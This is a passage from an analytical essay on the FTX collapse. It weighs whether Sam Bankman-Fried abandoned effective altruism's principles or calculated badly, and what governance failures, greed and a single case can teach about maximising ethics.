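The philosopher Eden Lin read the messages differently in a comment on Daily Nous. Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried that he had once told her people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, and Lin thinks this was the claim he was disowning. On that reading, he sincerely wanted to do good but had only pretended to accept limits on how to do it. His spokesperson later told the New Yorker that he had always deeply believed in EA, but thought companies do many things partly to look like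 "good actors".

Other commenters disagreed with Lin. In the earlier conversation, Bankman-Fried had said that there must be *some* line, and that a harmful business makes it harder to find partners for philanthropy. One commenter thought he was taking back only the second point, because he had come to believe that people judge a business by whether it wins. The messages are too short to settle this, and he had strong reasons to manage what people thought of him when he wrote them.

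If Lin is right, Bankman-Fried pretended to have constraints, as critics of self-modification had predicted some consequentialists would. The pretence worked for years, on professional investors as well as customers. Some people suspected him. In August 2022 a crypto trader told a friend that he seemed "a bit evil while trying to portray the good guy front". The trader kept money on FTX anyway and lost most of his savings. In Gauthier's model, people who recognise a cheat refuse to deal with him, but this trader apparently relied on the exchange without much trusting the man who ran it.

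### Whether he abandoned EA's principles

Within days of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that if people at FTX had deceived others and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said EA had emphasised honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years, and pointed to his book and to Karnofsky's warning about maximising, published two months earlier. He thought Bankman-Fried must have considered himself above such things.

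MacAskill was right that EA's leading writers had advised against this sort of conduct. The advice was less clearly one of EA's principles. Karnofsky had credited members' good judgement, more than EA's ideas, with keeping the movement out of trouble, and MacAskill's two-part definition of EA doesn't rule out fraud. A committed consequentialist could therefore ignore the advice and still think he was following the principles.

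A movement whose best-known idea is to do the most good will struggle to judge a member who claims to be doing it, because the idea is too vague to show whether the member is right. A Victorian family with the motto "act with virtue" would have the same problem if the father threw out his daughter for supporting votes for women. He might tell her that she had betrayed the family's principles while she thought she had lived up to them, and the motto would be too vague to settle the disagreement.

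Daily Nous also doubted how firmly EA's leaders held the constraints. MacAskill had written that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when doing so would lead to the best outcome. Daily Nous doubted that he fully believed this, since any moral philosopher can think of exceptions to so simple a rule. It accepted that EA is compatible with strict constraints in theory, but thought that EA in practice amounts to something like utilitarianism.

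### Stronger rules or a better calculation

Some EA members concluded that the movement needed more respect for side constraints. Others, including Hiller, thought Bankman-Fried had calculated badly. Hiller called the decision to risk customers' money "remarkably short-sighted", because Bankman-Fried could have built FTX more slowly and kept his good reputation in finance.

An invented example shows where these diagnoses differ. Suppose a founder owns an exchange worth $6 billion and a trading firm that is about to fail. If he lets the firm fail, he keeps the $6 billion. If he rescues it with customers' deposits, there is a 60% chance that prices recover and he ends up with $14 billion, and a 40% chance that he loses everything and does $10 billion of harm to his customers and the causes he supports.

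If he counts only his own fortune, the rescue is worth 0.6 × 14, or $8.4 billion, and looks better than letting the firm fail. If he also counts the harm to others, he must subtract 0.4 × 10, or $4 billion, which leaves $4.4 billion, and he should let the firm fail. Ignoring that harm is the naive consequentialist's mistake, and taking a longer view corrects it.

But even with the harm included, the calculation favours the rescue once the chance of recovery is above two-thirds. A founder whose true chance is 60% therefore needs to overestimate it by only seven percentage points to believe that taking the deposits is justified. If he followed a rule against touching customers' money, he wouldn't need to estimate the chance at all.

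Bankman-Fried's testimony suggests how quickly such an estimate can go wrong. He told the jury that he had tweeted "FTX is fine. Assets are fine" because he believed Alameda was worth about $10 billion more than it owed. He said that within days the figure had dropped to just above zero, and that he deleted the tweet when he learned this. The jury didn't believe he had acted in good faith, but even by his own account, the safety of customers' money depended on that estimate.

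Eric Schliesser, a philosopher quoted in Daily Nous, complains that utilitarians always explain disasters by blaming misguided practitioners or the wrong sort of utilitarianism. He thinks a theory about consequences ought to account for the consequences of believing it. Kian Mintz-Woo replies that utilitarians do account for them when they separate the standard of rightness from the method of deciding. The blog adds that simplified versions of every moral theory go wrong in public. For example, some people have murdered unbelievers because they thought God commanded it.

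Both replies are reasonable defences of utilitarianism as a theory, but they don't help much with people who know the sophisticated version and still decide by calculating consequences directly. Status may encourage this. If a movement trusts its best thinkers to go by consequences alone, others can look like top thinkers by doing the same.

### Power and a rule that already existed

Another diagnosis is that the problem was unchecked power, and that more deontology would not have helped. Ordinary moral rules suit ordinary, foreseeable situations. Someone in charge of a huge company faces unfamiliar choices, often without reliable probabilities, so nobody can say beforehand which rules will help. A rule against murder would not have protected FTX's customers. "Do not misuse customer funds" is better, but a desperate founder can tell himself that a short loan to his other company isn't misuse.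 A rule against using customers' money to prop up an insolvent hedge fund while hoping to win it back would have covered the case exactly, but people could write it only after the event.

This last claim seems wrong. Bankman-Fried had told the public that FTX did not invest client assets, and that statement was specific enough to rule out what he did. Wang testified that he knew it was wrong to use the money because customers hadn't agreed to it and Bankman-Fried had promised not to. An elected leader has some mandate to make hard trade-offs for other people, but FTX's customers had given Bankman-Fried none. He could have asked himself whether they would agree if they knew everything, and he would easily have seen that they wouldn't.

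The case for the remedy, putting checks on powerful people, is stronger. FTX had a clear rule, but nobody could make its founder follow it. Its general counsel, Can Sun, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money, and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, often objected to the spending on property and celebrity endorsements, and said he wanted to resign. Neither could overrule Bankman-Fried, who controlled both FTX and Alameda Research. An independent board or a separate firm holding the deposits might have stopped him, whether or not he was a utilitarian.

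### Greed and poor management

A simpler explanation is that Bankman-Fried stole money because he wanted it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quotes the appeals court's finding that he used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank". People commit fraud for reasons unrelated to moral philosophy, and someone trying to maximise donations has little reason to live lavishly.

But Bankman-Fried's political donations and investments could have served either greed or a plan to do good. For example, he was an early backer of the AI company Anthropic, and said in October 2026 that if it helped make AI safer, this would "break up the solid wall of negativity a bit". Daily Nous mentions that the two motives could combine through moral licensing, in which people who believe they are doing good feel freer to behave badly.

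Bankman-Fried blames poor management and bad luck. He told the jury that his biggest mistake was having no dedicated risk management team, and he told The Economist in 2026 that FTX had suffered "a run on the bank". McKay replies that FTX was already insolvent when the run began. Weak management may explain why nobody caught the problem sooner, but it doesn't explain false records. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried told him to backdate and falsify revenue figures.

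The explanations could all be true. A person could take the money partly out of greed, excuse it with a calculation about the greater good, and get away with it because nobody had the power to check. The court had to decide only whether Bankman-Fried meant to deceive people, so the verdict doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### How much to learn from one fraud

EA's warnings against breaking moral rules for the greater good evidently didn't stop everyone who had reason to know about them. If Lin's reading is correct, FTX is also a counterexample to the claim that anyone sophisticated enough to follow debates about utilitarianism will see that it doesn't justify crime.

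It's much harder to learn from one case whether maximisers are *more* likely to commit fraud. Suppose 1% of other founders commit a major fraud, and you think the rate among maximising founders is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. If you picked one maximising founder at random and found that he had committed a major fraud, you should become 67% confident in the higher rate. But people started examining Bankman-Fried's philosophy because his exchange had collapsed, so he wasn't a random pick and this calculation doesn't apply to him.

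How much this matters depends on how many similar founders there are. If there are 20, the chance that at least one commits a major fraud is 33% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower one, so a single fraud should still raise your confidence to about 65%. If there are 500, at least one fraud is almost certain at either rate, so seeing one should barely change your confidence. To compare the rates, you would have to count the maximising founders who stayed honest and the frauds by people who weren't trying to maximise anything beyond their own income.

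The case also fits only part of the mechanism that worries critics of maximising. Cotton-Barratt's argument is about people who gradually pull away because they sense that someone is steering them. FTX's customers mostly stayed until they saw evidence about Alameda's finances, then left within days. The case better illustrates how someone can exploit an institution while it still works. Customers were used to exchanges holding their deposits, which made the deposits available to take.

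### The cost to effective altruism

The collapse damaged the reputations of both FTX and EA. MacAskill acknowledged that some of the goodwill towards Bankman-Fried and FTX came from their association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. He wrote that he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud". He resigned as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, which had given away FTX money to improve the long-run future. When the fund closed, EA lost one of its largest sources of money.

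Members also began to question their leaders. Several of Alameda's early staff had left in 2018, at least partly because of concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics, according to the husband of one of them. On the EA Forum, people asked who had known about these concerns and why prominent members had stayed close to him. Defenders pointed out that professional investors with money at stake had missed the fraud too. Critics answered that EA's leaders knew him personally, unlike most investors.

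Critics have a point about the 2018 warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried, since gossip is supposed to deter cheating in a small movement. But concerns about someone's business ethics are much weaker than evidence of fraud, and members had a strong incentive not to look closely at a donor who was funding so much of their work.

The association between EA and Sam Bankman-Fried has lasted outside the movement. In *Netflix's 'The Altruists' tells the story of Sam Bankman-Fried*, Fadel (2026) interviewed the showrunner and an actor from a new drama series about him in November 2026, four years after the bankruptcy. The series doesn't measure how many donors now trust EA less, but some viewers will first hear of the movement as the background to a fraud.
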